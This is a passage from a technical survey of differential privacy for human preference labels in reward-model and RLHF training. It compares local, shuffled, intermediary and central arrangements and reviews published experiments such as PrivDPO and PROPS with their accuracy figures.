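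The constants matter at realistic sizes. With 1,000 people, 500 labels each and ε = 1, the interval widths in Kent and colleagues' two-stage algorithm give an error of about 0.043 in the average share. In a simpler method, each device would draw a single bit that is 1 with probability equal to the person's share, then apply randomised response to it, for an error of about 0.034. The two-stage algorithm becomes more accurate only above about 840 labels per person.

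The vote also needs enough people. With 20 voters at ε = 1, Kent and colleagues' bound on the chance of picking the wrong interval is above one, so it guarantees nothing. With 500 voters it is below one in a billion. Collecting more labels from the same people cannot reduce the error to zero, because each person can send only a limited amount of information. For 40 people at ε = 0.1, if the constant is one, the lower bound on the error is about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, however many labels each person supplies.

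Both results assume that everyone's labels come from the same distribution. Real labellers have different opinions, so their shares may differ by far more than 1/√m, and a narrow interval would then exclude the shares of people with unusual views. Both results also assume that everyone has the same number of labels, which is not the case in Community Alignment. *Distribution-Aware Mean Estimation under User-level Local Differential Privacy* (Pla, Richard and Vono, 2024) drops this second assumption. In its model, the collector knows how the number of labels per person is distributed across the population, but not how many labels a particular person has. The paper's upper and lower bounds for estimating an average agree up to logarithmic factors when there are many people.

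A reward model needs more than one average. A device with hundreds of labels on different comparisons has more than one bit to protect, so the extra factor of d from private prompts can apply even when the prompts are public. Kent and colleagues' theorem for averages of d numbers requires Nε² to exceed a constant times d·ln(ed). For 4,096 features at ε = 1, that is about 38,000 people if the constant is one, ten times as many as in Community Alignment.

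Having many labels per person can help if only a few features matter. With enough data of its own, each device can identify the features with a non-zero average and report only on those. Kent and colleagues show that one can then estimate an average with few non-zero entries in cases where the same total number of observations, one per person, would not be enough. They prove this for averages, not for reward weights.

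### Private reward training with a trusted collector

Zhang and colleagues apply labeller-level privacy to the reward model itself. Their definition extends label privacy from a single label to all of one person's labels, so the two datasets being compared may differ in any or all of them.

They first analyse randomised response with ε/m for each label. For a linear reward with d features and the best possible coverage, the bound on weight error is of order

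d√m/(ε√N)

when m is large. It grows with the number of labels per person, for the same reason as in the table above.

Their own algorithm, AUP-RLHF, uses a trusted collector. At each training step, the collector selects a batch of labellers and averages the gradient over each labeller's labels. If labellers have similar preferences, these averages differ by only about 1/√m. The collector uses a noisy count to check that most of the averages are close together, and stops training if they are not. To remove outliers, it then leaves out any labeller whose average is close to fewer than half of the others, keeps any whose average is close to at least two thirds, and keeps those in between with a probability that rises from zero to one. Finally, the collector averages the remaining gradients and adds noise proportional to 1/√m.

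The usual alternative, user-wise DP-SGD, limits each labeller's average gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds noise in proportion to that maximum, so the noise is no smaller when the averages are nearly identical. AUP-RLHF uses the agreement between labellers to add less noise, but it also learns least from people whose preferences are unusual.

With the best possible coverage, the bound on its weight error is of order

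d/√(Nm) + d^(3/2)/(εN√m),

ignoring logarithms. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same first term and a privacy term that is smaller by a factor of d. The same gap appeared in the central bounds for single labels.

Both terms shrink with √m, so they are equal at N = d/ε² people, regardless of how many labels each person supplies. In the label-level case, a similar formula gave the number of labels at which privacy noise fell below sampling error, but here it gives the number of people. For 4,096 features at ε = 1, that is 4,096 people, more than the whole Community Alignment workforce, and including the omitted logarithms and constants would probably raise that number. Asking the same annotators for more labels would improve the model, but privacy noise would still account for the same share of the error.

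The accuracy guarantee also requires impractically long training. The number of steps in the theorem grows with the square of the number of labels, so 90,000 labels would need about eight billion steps. The experiments used five passes over the data.

### Experiments with grouped labels

Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on film-review sentiment, with 2,500 labellers and ten labels each, and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 labellers and 50 labels each. They trained only the last layer of a small reward model and used PPO to train language models with two and seven billion parameters. They set δ to 10⁻⁵ and compared AUP-RLHF with randomised response, user-wise DP-SGD and a method that protects single labels strongly enough to cover a whole group of them.

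AUP-RLHF outperformed the other private methods on both tasks. For summarization, GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with those of the same model before preference training. The two-billion-parameter model won 39% of these comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. At ε = 3 every private method won less than half the time, so private preference training made the summaries worse. At ε = 8 it helped, but the guarantee allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of almost 3,000.

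The comparison makes the local model look worse than it needs to. At ε = 3, dividing the budget among 50 labels leaves 0.06 for each, so the 90,000 randomised labels have an effective size of about 81. If each labeller had sent one label, chosen at random and randomised with the full ε, the effective size would have been about 1,475. At ε = 8, the two effective sizes are about 574 and 1,798. Zhang and colleagues did not test this alternative, or any method in which each device sends a single summary.

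They measured how noise changes when the same total number of labels comes from fewer people. The table gives the noise added during training on the summaries.

| Labels per person | AUP-RLHF, ε = 1 | AUP-RLHF, ε = 8 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 1 | User-wise DP-SGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 1.63 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 2.43 | 0.19 | 2.40 | 0.75 |

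Increasing the labels per person from five to 50 cuts the number of people to a tenth and, at ε = 1, multiplies AUP-RLHF's noise by 6.6. At 50 labels per person, the algorithm has lost its advantage over user-wise DP-SGD. Every simulated labeller had the same number of labels, so these experiments do not show what happens when a few people supply a large part of the data.

### Forty labellers or a thousand

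Suppose a developer wants the average, across N labellers, of the share of comparisons in which each labeller prefers the longer response. Changing everything one labeller contributed can change this average by up to 1/N, so a guarantee that covers all of a labeller's labels requires a trusted collector to add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2/(εN). With 40 labellers and ε = 1, this is 0.035. If each labeller has 500 labels and the guarantee covers only one label, the standard deviation is 0.00007, which is 500 times smaller.

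In the local model, each device turns its share into one bit, as described above, and randomises it. The error in the average, including sampling error, is then about c(ε)/(2√N). How this compares with the central error depends on how much the labellers agree.

The table covers two extremes at ε = 1. In the first two rows, half the labellers always prefer the longer response and half never do. In the last two, all labellers have the same preferences, and each supplies 500 labels that are evenly split on average.

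| Labellers | Sampling error | Central noise | Total error, central | Total error, local | Local ÷ central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, opposed | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| 1,000, opposed | 0.016 | 0.0014 | 0.016 | 0.034 | 2.2 |
| 40, same preferences | 0.0035 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000, same preferences | 0.0007 | 0.0014 | 0.0016 | 0.034 | 22 |

When labellers disagree completely, 500 labels from one person provide no more information about the population than one label. Sampling error is then large under either model, and the local error is at most c(ε), or 2.2, times the central error. At ε = 0.1 this limit is higher, and the ratio rises from 4.4 with 40 people to 15 with 1,000.

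When labellers agree, sampling error is small and most of the error is privacy noise. With N people, this noise shrinks as 1/N in the central model and 1/√N in the local model, so the trusted collector's advantage grows as √N. More labels from the same 40 people would hardly change the ratio of 4.8, because the central error is already almost all privacy noise.

Better algorithms reduce the noise under both models but don't change this pattern. Kent and colleagues compare the best achievable rates for estimating an average. The table gives these rates for one feature and two ways of collecting 500,000 labels, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

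| What ε protects | Central noise | Local noise | Local ÷ central, 40 people with 12,500 labels each | Local ÷ central, 1,000 people with 500 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1/(εNm) | 1/(ε√(Nm)) | 707 | 707 |
| One person | 1/(εN√m) | 1/(ε√(Nm)) | 6.3 | 32 |

Moving from label privacy to labeller privacy multiplies the best central noise by √m but does not change the order of the local noise, as long as m is not extremely large. The ratio of local to central noise therefore falls from √(Nm), which grows with every label, to √N, which grows only when the developer recruits more people. Collecting more labels from the same people still improves accuracy under both the central and local models.

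## Arrangements between the two models: shufflers and trusted intermediaries

A developer can avoid both seeing every true label and relying on heavily randomised ones if another party stands between the labellers and the developer and passes on only a shuffled batch or a total. For a simple count of votes, this recovers most of the accuracy lost under the local model without showing anyone a true vote. Preference labels are harder to protect this way, because a label is useful only with its prompt and responses, and these can reveal who gave it.

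### How mixing adds privacy

In the shuffle model, each device lightly randomises its data, encrypts the result so that only the developer can read it, and sends it to a shuffler. The shuffler removes the senders' names and puts the messages in random order before passing them to the developer, who therefore does not know who sent each one. *Differentially Private Triangle and 4-Cycle Counting in the Shuffle Model* (2022) notes that this works only if the shuffler and the developer do not collude.

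The extra privacy comes from the randomness in other people's reports. Randomised response with parameter ε₀ is equivalent to reporting a fair coin flip with probability 2/(e^ε₀ + 1) and the true label otherwise. At ε₀ = 2 that probability is 24%. If 10,000 people answer the same question, about 2,400 reports are coin flips, and the number of As among them has a standard deviation of about 24. One labeller's vote changes the total number of As by at most one, so it is hard to detect against that variation.

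Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, proved that n shuffled reports, each ε₀-private by itself, are together (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε ≤ ln(1 + [(e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)] · [8√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n]),

as long as ε₀ is at most ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))). For n = 10,000, ε₀ = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.50. To give labellers ε = 0.5 against the developer, each device can therefore flip 12% of labels instead of 38%. The standard error of an evenly split vote falls from 0.020 to 0.0066, compared with 0.0050 for a trusted collector.

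The penalty also shrinks as the number of labels, n, grows. With a million labels, ε₀ can rise to about 6 for the same ε, and the flips increase the error by only 0.5%. In general, e^ε₀ can grow in proportion to n. For a count, privacy with shuffling therefore adds an error that falls like 1/(εn), up to logarithmic factors, as it does with a trusted collector, instead of multiplying the error as local privacy does.

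The formula is conservative. In the example with 10,000 votes, a normal approximation puts the true ε near 0.08. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar gave a tighter formula in *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2022). They later found an error in the proof and restricted the result to certain kinds of randomiser. The exact value is hard to compute for general reports, and researchers are still looking for better bounds, as in *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025).

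All of the gain in accuracy comes from weakening the local guarantee. If labellers insist on ε₀ = 0.5 because they do not trust the shuffler, the developer receives the same noisy reports in a different order, and the error stays at 0.020. Garcelon and colleagues made this point about any fixed local ε in their paper on reinforcement learning. At a fixed ε₀, shuffling only strengthens the guarantee against the developer. If the shuffler and the developer collude, a labeller has only the local guarantee, which is weak at ε₀ = 2 and offers almost no protection at ε₀ = 6.

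### Linear bandits with a shuffler

An online learner cannot wait for all T users before shuffling their reports, so it has to work in batches. *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2022) applies the same policy to B users in a row. Each device sends noisy versions of its contributions to LinUCB's two running totals, and the shuffler mixes the batch. The noise in a batch's total no longer grows with B, so over T/B batches the noise adds up to about √(T/B)/ε instead of √T/ε. Larger batches reduce the noise but leave the policy out of date for longer. Setting B to about T^(3/5) best balances these effects and gives regret of order T^(3/5)/√ε.

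For a million users, T^(3/5) is about 4,000, compared with about 1,000 for √T and 32,000 for T^(3/4), the joint and local rates known at the time. In simulations with five features and 20,000 users, the shuffled algorithm's regret was also between the regrets of the joint and local algorithms at ε = 0.2, 1 and 10.

Garcelon, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits*, derived a slower regret rate, T^(2/3)/ε^(1/3), using separate schedules for the shuffler and the learner. Chowdhury and Zhou believe the proof has a gap, because one step fails if noise makes the coverage matrix shrink. In Garcelon and colleagues' analysis, the local privacy parameter has to be about ε^(2/3)·T^(1/6) to reach T^(2/3), or 6.3 for a million users at ε = 0.5. If the local parameter stays fixed, the regret bound returns to T^(3/4).

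More recently, *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* reached regret of order √(d³T/ε) with a shuffler when contexts are random, including for logistic rewards. Local algorithms have improved too, and Chen and Rakhlin's bound of √(d³T)/ε is higher by a factor of only 1/√ε, or 1.4 at ε = 0.5. But their algorithm is too slow to run at scale, so the advantage of shuffling may still be larger in practice than in the bounds.

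More noise is needed when users return, because their data then appears in several batches. If each user can take part in up to T^(1/3) batches, Chowdhury and Zhou's regret bound rises to T^(2/3), the same rate they derive for a trusted collector that protects everything a returning user contributes.

### Three labellers and three prompts

The server can use a bandit report without the sender's name because the device has already combined the reward with the features, and the server needs only the sum of the reports. To use a preference label, however, the developer has to know which pair of responses it refers to.

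Suppose Ana compares two answers about abortion, Ben two about taxes and Chloe two about vaccines. Their devices apply randomised response at ε₀ = 1, so each report is true with probability 0.73, and send "abortion, A", "taxes, B" and "vaccines, A" through a shuffler. If the developer has a list of who received which prompt, it can match each report to its labeller. The shuffler therefore leaves Ana's privacy parameter at 1, and would do so even with 10,000 labellers.

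The devices could leave out the topic and send only the labels. The developer would then receive two As and a B in random order. Because "A" means a different response in each pair, the reward model could learn nothing from the labels about abortion, taxes or vaccines.

Suppose that the three prompts are assigned at random and the developer does not know who received which. As a hard case, suppose it does know that Ben and Chloe would both choose B on the abortion pair. If Ana would choose A, the abortion report is A with probability 0.42, because there is only a one-in-three chance that it came from her. If she would choose B, the probability is 0.27. The ratio is 1.57, so this report reveals her view on abortion with an ε of only 0.45.

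Three people are still too few for a good guarantee. Suppose Ben and Chloe would choose B on every pair, and the developer wants to know whether Ana would always choose A or always choose B. If all three reports are A, the ratio is again e^1, or about 2.7. With thousands of labellers, outcomes this revealing become rare enough for δ to cover them.

Feldman and colleagues' theorem applies directly to secret random assignment, because it covers the case where people are first put in random order and each position can have a different randomiser. Here each position is a pair of responses. With 10,000 labellers and one pair each, ε₀ = 2 again gives ε = 0.50, and every label stays linked to its pair.

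### Assignments that hide the labeller

The simplest way to keep the assignment secret is for each device to download the whole list of pairs, draw one at random, and send the pair's number with the noisy label through the shuffler. If the device requested a single pair from the developer, the request could reveal the assignment. The draw also must not depend on who the person is, because if only nurses receive medical questions, a label for a medical question probably came from a nurse.

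A developer can instead give the same pair to many people. Mixing then hides each person among the others in the group, even if the developer knows who was in it. But at δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem applies only when more than 232 people label each pair. With 1,000 people per pair, an ε of 0.5 allows an ε₀ of about 0.9, a modest improvement. Ten thousand labels would then cover ten pairs, too few to train a reward model with more than ten features.

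*Label differential privacy via clustering* (2021) suggests a compromise that groups records with similar public features and lets users exchange flipped labels directly, without a shuffler. With preference data, a label could move to another pair whose responses differ in a similar way, which would blur the differences within a group. Only the local guarantee protects a label from the user who receives it.

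None of these procedures helps when people compare answers to their own questions in a hosted chat service. The service generated both answers for a particular account, so its operator already knows who received them.

### A labelling company in the middle

Professional annotators often work through a labelling company, which knows who they are and what they chose. The company can randomise the labels before passing them to the developer. An annotator then has a privacy guarantee against the developer, but not against the company or anyone who breaks into its servers.

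Richard gives two examples of data leaking from organisations that people trusted. In 2015, hackers exposed the data of 32 million users of the dating service Ashley Madison. Some of the UK Biobank's health and genetic data on 500,000 people ended up on GitHub by accident, and journalists identified some of the people even though the data did not include names.

The effect on accuracy depends on what the company sends. If it randomises each label separately and the developer knows who labelled which pair, the developer receives the same data as in the local model. The error grows by c(ε), even though the annotators must trust a collector. The only advantage over the local model is that a dishonest annotator cannot skip the randomisation.

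The company can do better by acting as a shuffler. If it assigns pairs at random, keeps the assignment secret and removes the names, it can flip labels at ε₀ = 2 and still give each of 10,000 annotators ε = 0.5 against the developer. This holds only if each annotator supplies a single label, because the privacy losses from several labels add up.

The most accurate option is for the company to train the reward model itself and release only a differentially private version. This is the central model, with the company as the trusted collector. The developer cannot reuse the labels to train a different model unless the company runs private training again, which uses more of the privacy budget.

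### Adding up model updates

Federated learning keeps preference records on people's devices. The server sends out the current model, each device computes an update from its own records, and the server combines the updates. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes one such system, FedBiscuit, which trains a small model on the device to choose between responses and leaves the main language model unchanged.

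Keeping the records on the device does not by itself protect the label. With a linear reward, the update from one comparison is a multiple of the feature difference x, which a developer who knows the pair of responses can calculate. The update points along x if the labeller preferred response 1 and in the opposite direction otherwise, so it reveals the label.

Secure aggregation prevents the developer from seeing individual updates. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which each device splits its update into two shares that look random on their own and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the two sums together give the total update. Nobody can reconstruct one person's update as long as at least one server is honest.

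The total still needs noise, because an exact sum can reveal one person's label to someone who knows all the others. Each device can add a small part of the noise, so the total contains about as much as a trusted collector would have added. Privacy then adds a term to the error, as in the central model.

Secure aggregation also avoids the problem with shuffled labels. The device combines the label with its prompt and responses before sending anything, so the developer never has to match a label to a pair. The guarantee therefore holds even if the developer knows who received which prompt. Each training step requires estimating an average of many numbers, and Talwar and colleagues report that aggregation does this much more accurately than shuffling at the same level of privacy.

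Their design also selects devices at random and hides which ones took part. With typical settings for training across many devices, this lowers ε from about 100 to about 1. Random selection would not help a developer who receives separate labels for public prompts. As *Label differential privacy via clustering* points out, the missing labels would show who had been left out.

The table compares these arrangements for 10,000 labellers who each provide one label. The developer estimates how often people prefer the longer response. Each labeller has a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.5 against the developer, with δ = 10⁻⁶ where the method requires it.

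| Arrangement | Whom labellers must trust | Protection if that trust fails | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each device randomises its label fully | Nobody | ε = 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Shuffler with secret random assignment | The shuffler, not to collude with the developer | ε = 2 | 0.0066 |
| Company flips each label, assignment known | The company | None | 0.020 |
| Company releases one noisy total | The company | None | 0.0050 |
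| Secure aggregation, devices share the noise | At least one of two servers | Almost none | 0.0051 |

### Apple's comparisons of synthetic emails

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a system Apple has deployed to collect comparisons in noisy form, though they are not people's judgements of AI responses. The system is meant to produce realistic artificial emails for training and testing features such as email summaries, without collecting real ones.

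Apple uses a language model to write many synthetic emails on different topics. It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest embedding. It sends Apple a noisy signal showing which one it picked, with no IP address or account identifier attached. Apple learns which synthetic emails devices choose most often and can write variations on them for another round, for example by replacing tennis with football. Apple's privacy notice of September 2026 still limits this kind of collection to people who share device analytics.

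The design suits noisy reports because Apple needs only the total number of choices for each synthetic email. Training a reward model this way would require reports on thousands of different pairs, with far fewer reports on each. In Apple's system, the device also makes each choice by measuring similarity, so the choice does not reflect a person's preference. No developer appears to have described a comparable system for people's own choices between AI responses.

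Apple's experience with photos shows why a company might add an intermediary. According to *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*, Apple first tried local privacy alone to learn what people photograph at popular places, but the noise hid all but the strongest patterns. It then combined lighter local noise with secure aggregation. Each device picks one photo at random, encodes its place and category as a list of zeros with a single 1, flips some of the entries, and splits the result between two servers with separate keys. The servers release totals only for groups above a minimum size, and Apple used groups of 150,000 devices. Apple used this method to estimate frequencies for 4.5 million combinations of place and category.

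## Experiments with language models

The bounds so far apply to reward models with a short list of known features, or to algorithms that find an exact minimum. Language models have billions of adjustable parameters and training only approximates a minimum, so the bounds can't be used to determine how much privacy degrades these models in practice. Researchers have trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on randomised preference signals. At ε between 0.5 and 2, most of these models still learned a good part of what they would have learned from raw labels. The usual method for a trusted collector often did worse, although it protected more of the data.

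### Early work with a trusted collector

The usual method for training neural networks with central differential privacy is DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum over each batch. Wu, Inan and colleagues began the study of private preference training in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which combined noisy gradients with reinforcement learning. They split the data into three parts, one for each stage of training. In one task, GPT-2 Large, trained to write positive film reviews, reached an average reward of 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.45 for the best non-private model. This task didn't use human preferences, but a second task, summarisation, did. Wu and colleagues also found that privacy typically reduced reward less in larger models.

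Later work kept the trusted collector and changed the training. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) replaced DP-SGD with a private version of Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, and obtained better models. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the collector trains private reward models on clusters of similar records and uses them to produce synthetic comparisons. A developer can reuse these comparisons freely, just as they can reuse randomised labels.

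### Randomised labels and a one-billion-parameter model

In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Yulian Wu and colleagues tested their offline algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful assistants. The guarantee is local and covers only the label. They fitted the reward model to the randomised labels, then trained the policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

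The trained models had win rates of 0.530 at ε = 0.1, 0.554 at ε = 0.5 and 0.607 at ε = 2. The same model before preference training scored 0.538, and a model trained with DPO on raw labels scored 0.704. The test set had 2,313 comparisons, so each win rate has a standard error of about 0.01. The results at ε = 0.1 and 0.5 are therefore hard to distinguish from the score before preference training, while the gain at ε = 2 is clear.

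The difference between 0.607 and 0.704 reflects both privacy and a change of algorithm. DPO learned directly from the comparisons in the dataset, whereas the private method learned from a reward model's scores for about 8,000 generated responses, none longer than 64 tokens. The private method's pessimism also restrained the policy. Running that method on raw labels would have separated the effect of privacy from that of the algorithm, but Yulian Wu and colleagues did not do so.

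### One private layer on a frozen model

In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun trained a reward model on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They assumed a trusted data collector and protected each record in full, with δ = 10⁻⁵. They froze Gemma-2B-IT, a two-billion-parameter model, and used DP-SGD to train only a final layer with 2,049 parameters.

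On 8,000 test comparisons, the reward model gave the preferred response the higher score 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The two alternatives from the simulations, (1) DPO with noisy gradients and (2) private training split between reward model and policy, reached only 52% to 53%.

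The comparison favours the frozen model in some ways. The other two methods trained 102,400 parameters, so DP-SGD added noise to 50 times as many numbers. Cho and Sun also scored those policies by the total probability each policy gave a response, which tends to be lower for longer responses whatever their quality. They did not train the final layer without privacy, so the experiment does not show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

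Their method leaves the language model unchanged, so it can only choose among the responses the model already gives. In one example, a user asked for a company founder's phone number. The reward model selected an invented number when there were two or four candidate responses, and a refusal when there were eight or more.

### Randomising the update instead of the label

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* introduces PrivDPO, which leaves the stored label unchanged and randomises its effect on training. Let v be the direction that the model's parameters must move to make response A more likely relative to response B, and let s be the model's current probability that B is preferred. Up to a constant factor, DPO moves the parameters by s·v if the labeller preferred A and by (s − 1)·v if the labeller preferred B. The label therefore determines only whether v is multiplied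 by s or by s − 1, and these two values always differ by exactly 1.

PrivDPO pushes the two points further apart and chooses between them at random. If the labeller preferred A, it replaces s with

s + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or

s − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

If the labeller preferred B, the same two values occur with their probabilities swapped. Each value is so at most e^ε times as likely under one label as under the other, which gives ε-differential privacy for the label. At ε = 0.5 and s = 0.3, a preference for A produces 1.84 with probability 0.62 and −2.24 with probability 0.38. The mean is 0.3, equal to s, so the update is correct on average.

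In practice, the trainer multiplies each record's loss by a random weight that has the same effect. Unlike DP-SGD, this doesn't require handling each record's gradient separately. Jiang and colleagues, who developed PrivDPO, found that it added almost no training time compared with ordinary DPO, whereas DP-SGD took six times as long.

PrivDPO assumes an attacker who sees the trained model and its intermediate versions, while the trainer holds the raw labels, so it guarantees central differential privacy. But it draws separate noise for every record, as a local method does, and loses accuracy in the same way.

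PrivDPO is equivalent to a local method that applies Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss for randomised labels to DPO, after dividing the loss by 2α − 1, where α is the probability of a true report. With this loss, a report for A moves the parameters by [s + 1/(e^ε − 1)]·v, and a report for B moves them by [s − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1)]·v. PrivDPO makes the same two updates with the same probabilities. For a single pass through the data, each labeller's device could therefore randomise the label and the developer could use the corrected loss, with the same accuracy and without labellers having to trust the developer. Jiang and colleagues' results therefore also measure how much accuracy is lost under local privacy, even though they ran their method centrally.

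### PrivDPO's results

Jiang and colleagues compared PrivDPO with ordinary DPO trained on randomised labels without correcting for the flips. They used three datasets and three models of about three billion parameters each. The table gives the results for Anthropic's data, which has about 161,000 comparisons. Reward accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which training raised the probability of the preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one.

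| Reward accuracy | Randomised labels, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Randomised labels, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | DPO, raw labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the reward margin most, the average gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses. PrivDPO's lead is much larger by this measure, but most of it is a difference of scale. Training on uncorrected randomised labels shrinks small reward gaps by a factor of about c(ε), which is 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 2.2 at ε = 1. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, PrivDPO's margin was 3.6 to 4.6 times that of the uncorrected labels at ε = 0.5, and 2.2 to 2.9 times at ε = 1. A general-purpose noise mechanism in the same tests,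 which also avoids bias, had larger margins than the uncorrected labels on Anthropic's data at ε = 1 but lower accuracy for all three models.

The correction helped large models more. At ε = 0.5, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 65.2% accuracy with PrivDPO, compared with 55.5% with uncorrected labels. Smaller PrivDPO models, also at ε = 0.5, won 56% to 79% of comparisons against models trained on uncorrected labels, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They won 40% to 50% against models trained with DPO on raw labels.

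Privacy also largely stopped a simple attack on the labels. The attacker guesses that the labeller preferred whichever response training made more likely. Jiang and colleagues measured how much better the attack worked on training data than on test data, after subtracting what the original model already revealed. This advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points for ordinary DPO and less than one point for PrivDPO at ε = 0.5.

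DP-SGD did poorly even with a much weaker guarantee. At ε = 16, it brought Qwen2.5-3B to 55% accuracy, compared with 64% for non-private DPO. Much of this poor performance is due to the model's size. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.37 in each of about three billion entries, so the noise vector had a length of about 20,000, while the sum of the 64 gradients in a batch had a length of at most 64 because each gradient's length was limited to 1. Jiang and colleagues tried several maximum gradient lengths but used the same learning rate and batch size as for the other methods, and changing these might have helped DP-SGD.

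### Central and local methods side by side

Teku, Tian and colleagues (2025) compared PROPS, a local method, with DP-SGD on the same models and data at the same ε. PROPS first randomises all the labels and trains a model on half of them. This model then predicts the labels for the other half. Where a prediction and a randomised label disagree, PROPS uses the one with the lower estimated error rate, and it trains the model further on the resulting labels. At ε = 0.1, randomised labels are wrong 47.5% of the time, so if the first model is right 53% of the time, its prediction replaces every randomised label it disagrees with. PROPS then uses the randomised labels in the second half only to estimate the first model's error rate.

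With GPT-4 as the judge, PROPS won or tied against DP-SGD in 51% to 81% of comparisons, across two GPT-2 models, two datasets and ε of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. It won or tied against plain randomised response more than half the time in 16 of 18 settings. These figures count ties in favour of PROPS, so a score slightly above 50% may not mean that it was better. More importantly, PROPS protects only the label, while DP-SGD also protects the prompt and responses. Teku and colleagues also ran DP-SGD with batches of only four records, which leaves little signal relative to the noise.

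Qi and colleagues found the same ordering on the World Values Survey. Their models predicted the median answer to each question, and they applied randomised response to that median rather than to each person's answer, so the collector saw all the raw answers and the guarantee was not local. With Qwen3.5-9B, the lowest error was 0.089 for randomised response, at ε = 16, and 0.145 for DP-SGD, at ε = 513. Non-private training had an error of 0.092. Randomised response almost never changes a label at ε = 16, so its slightly lower error than non-private training is chance variation.

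The results were more informative on a second dataset, which records how people in different countries answer opinion questions. Training with randomised response raised the similarity between the model's answers and people's from 0.686 to 0.748 at ε = 1 and to 0.836 at ε = 5. Training without privacy raised it to 0.843.

In these experiments, local methods, which need no trusted collector, beat DP-SGD, which does. A trusted collector could always match them by randomising the labels itself, so the results show that DP-SGD makes poor use of the collector's access when only the label needs protection and the model is large. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with grouped labels, which protected the same data under both arrangements, the trusted collector did better, but the local method used for comparison was wasteful. No published experiment appears to compare a good central method with a good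 local one for single preference labels on the same language model.

### Measured and predicted losses

The table gives the predicted effective sample size, n/c(ε)², for two of the experiments. This size would be lower if the comparisons were clear-cut. The Llama figures are win rates and the Qwen figures are reward accuracies, so only figures for the same model can be compared.

| Model and method | Labels | ε | Effective labels | Result |
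|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, reward model and PPO | 38,821 | 0.1 | 97 | 0.530 |
| | | 0.5 | 2,330 | 0.554 |
| | | 2 | 22,500 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PrivDPO | 161,000 | 0.5 | 9,700 | 59.4% |
| | | 1 | 34,400 | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DPO | 161,000 | No privacy | 161,000 | 64.8% |

Llama had no non-private run, but the prediction gives a rough idea of what one would have shown. Moving from ε = 2 to raw labels raises the effective number of labels by a factor of only 1.7. Extending the trend between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 gives a win rate of 0.61 to 0.62 with raw labels, whether the shortfall grows with c(ε) or c(ε)², or the win rate rises with the logarithm of the effective number. On that estimate, the change of algorithm accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.097 gap to DPO, but the figure is uncertain because the trend is based on only two points.

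PrivDPO allows a better test, because its private and non-private methods are nearly the same. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 1.2 points below non-private DPO at ε = 1 and 3.6 points below it at ε = 0.5, so the accuracy loss was about 3 times as large at ε = 0.5. This ratio should be 2.7 if accuracy falls in proportion to the estimation error, since the loss is then proportional to c(ε) − 1, and 4.3 if accuracy falls in proportion to the squared error. The measured ratio is between these values, so the loss grows with stronger privacy about as fast as the theory predicts.

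The loss is also small in absolute terms, even though the labels keep at most 6% of their information at ε = 0.5. Randomised response multiplies only the error that comes from having a limited number of labels. If accuracy falls in proportion to that error, the figures imply that the error lowers non-private DPO's accuracy by only about one percentage point, and that multiplying it by 4.1 lowers accuracy by about three more. Most wrong predictions would then have other causes, such as disagreement among labellers or the limits of the model.

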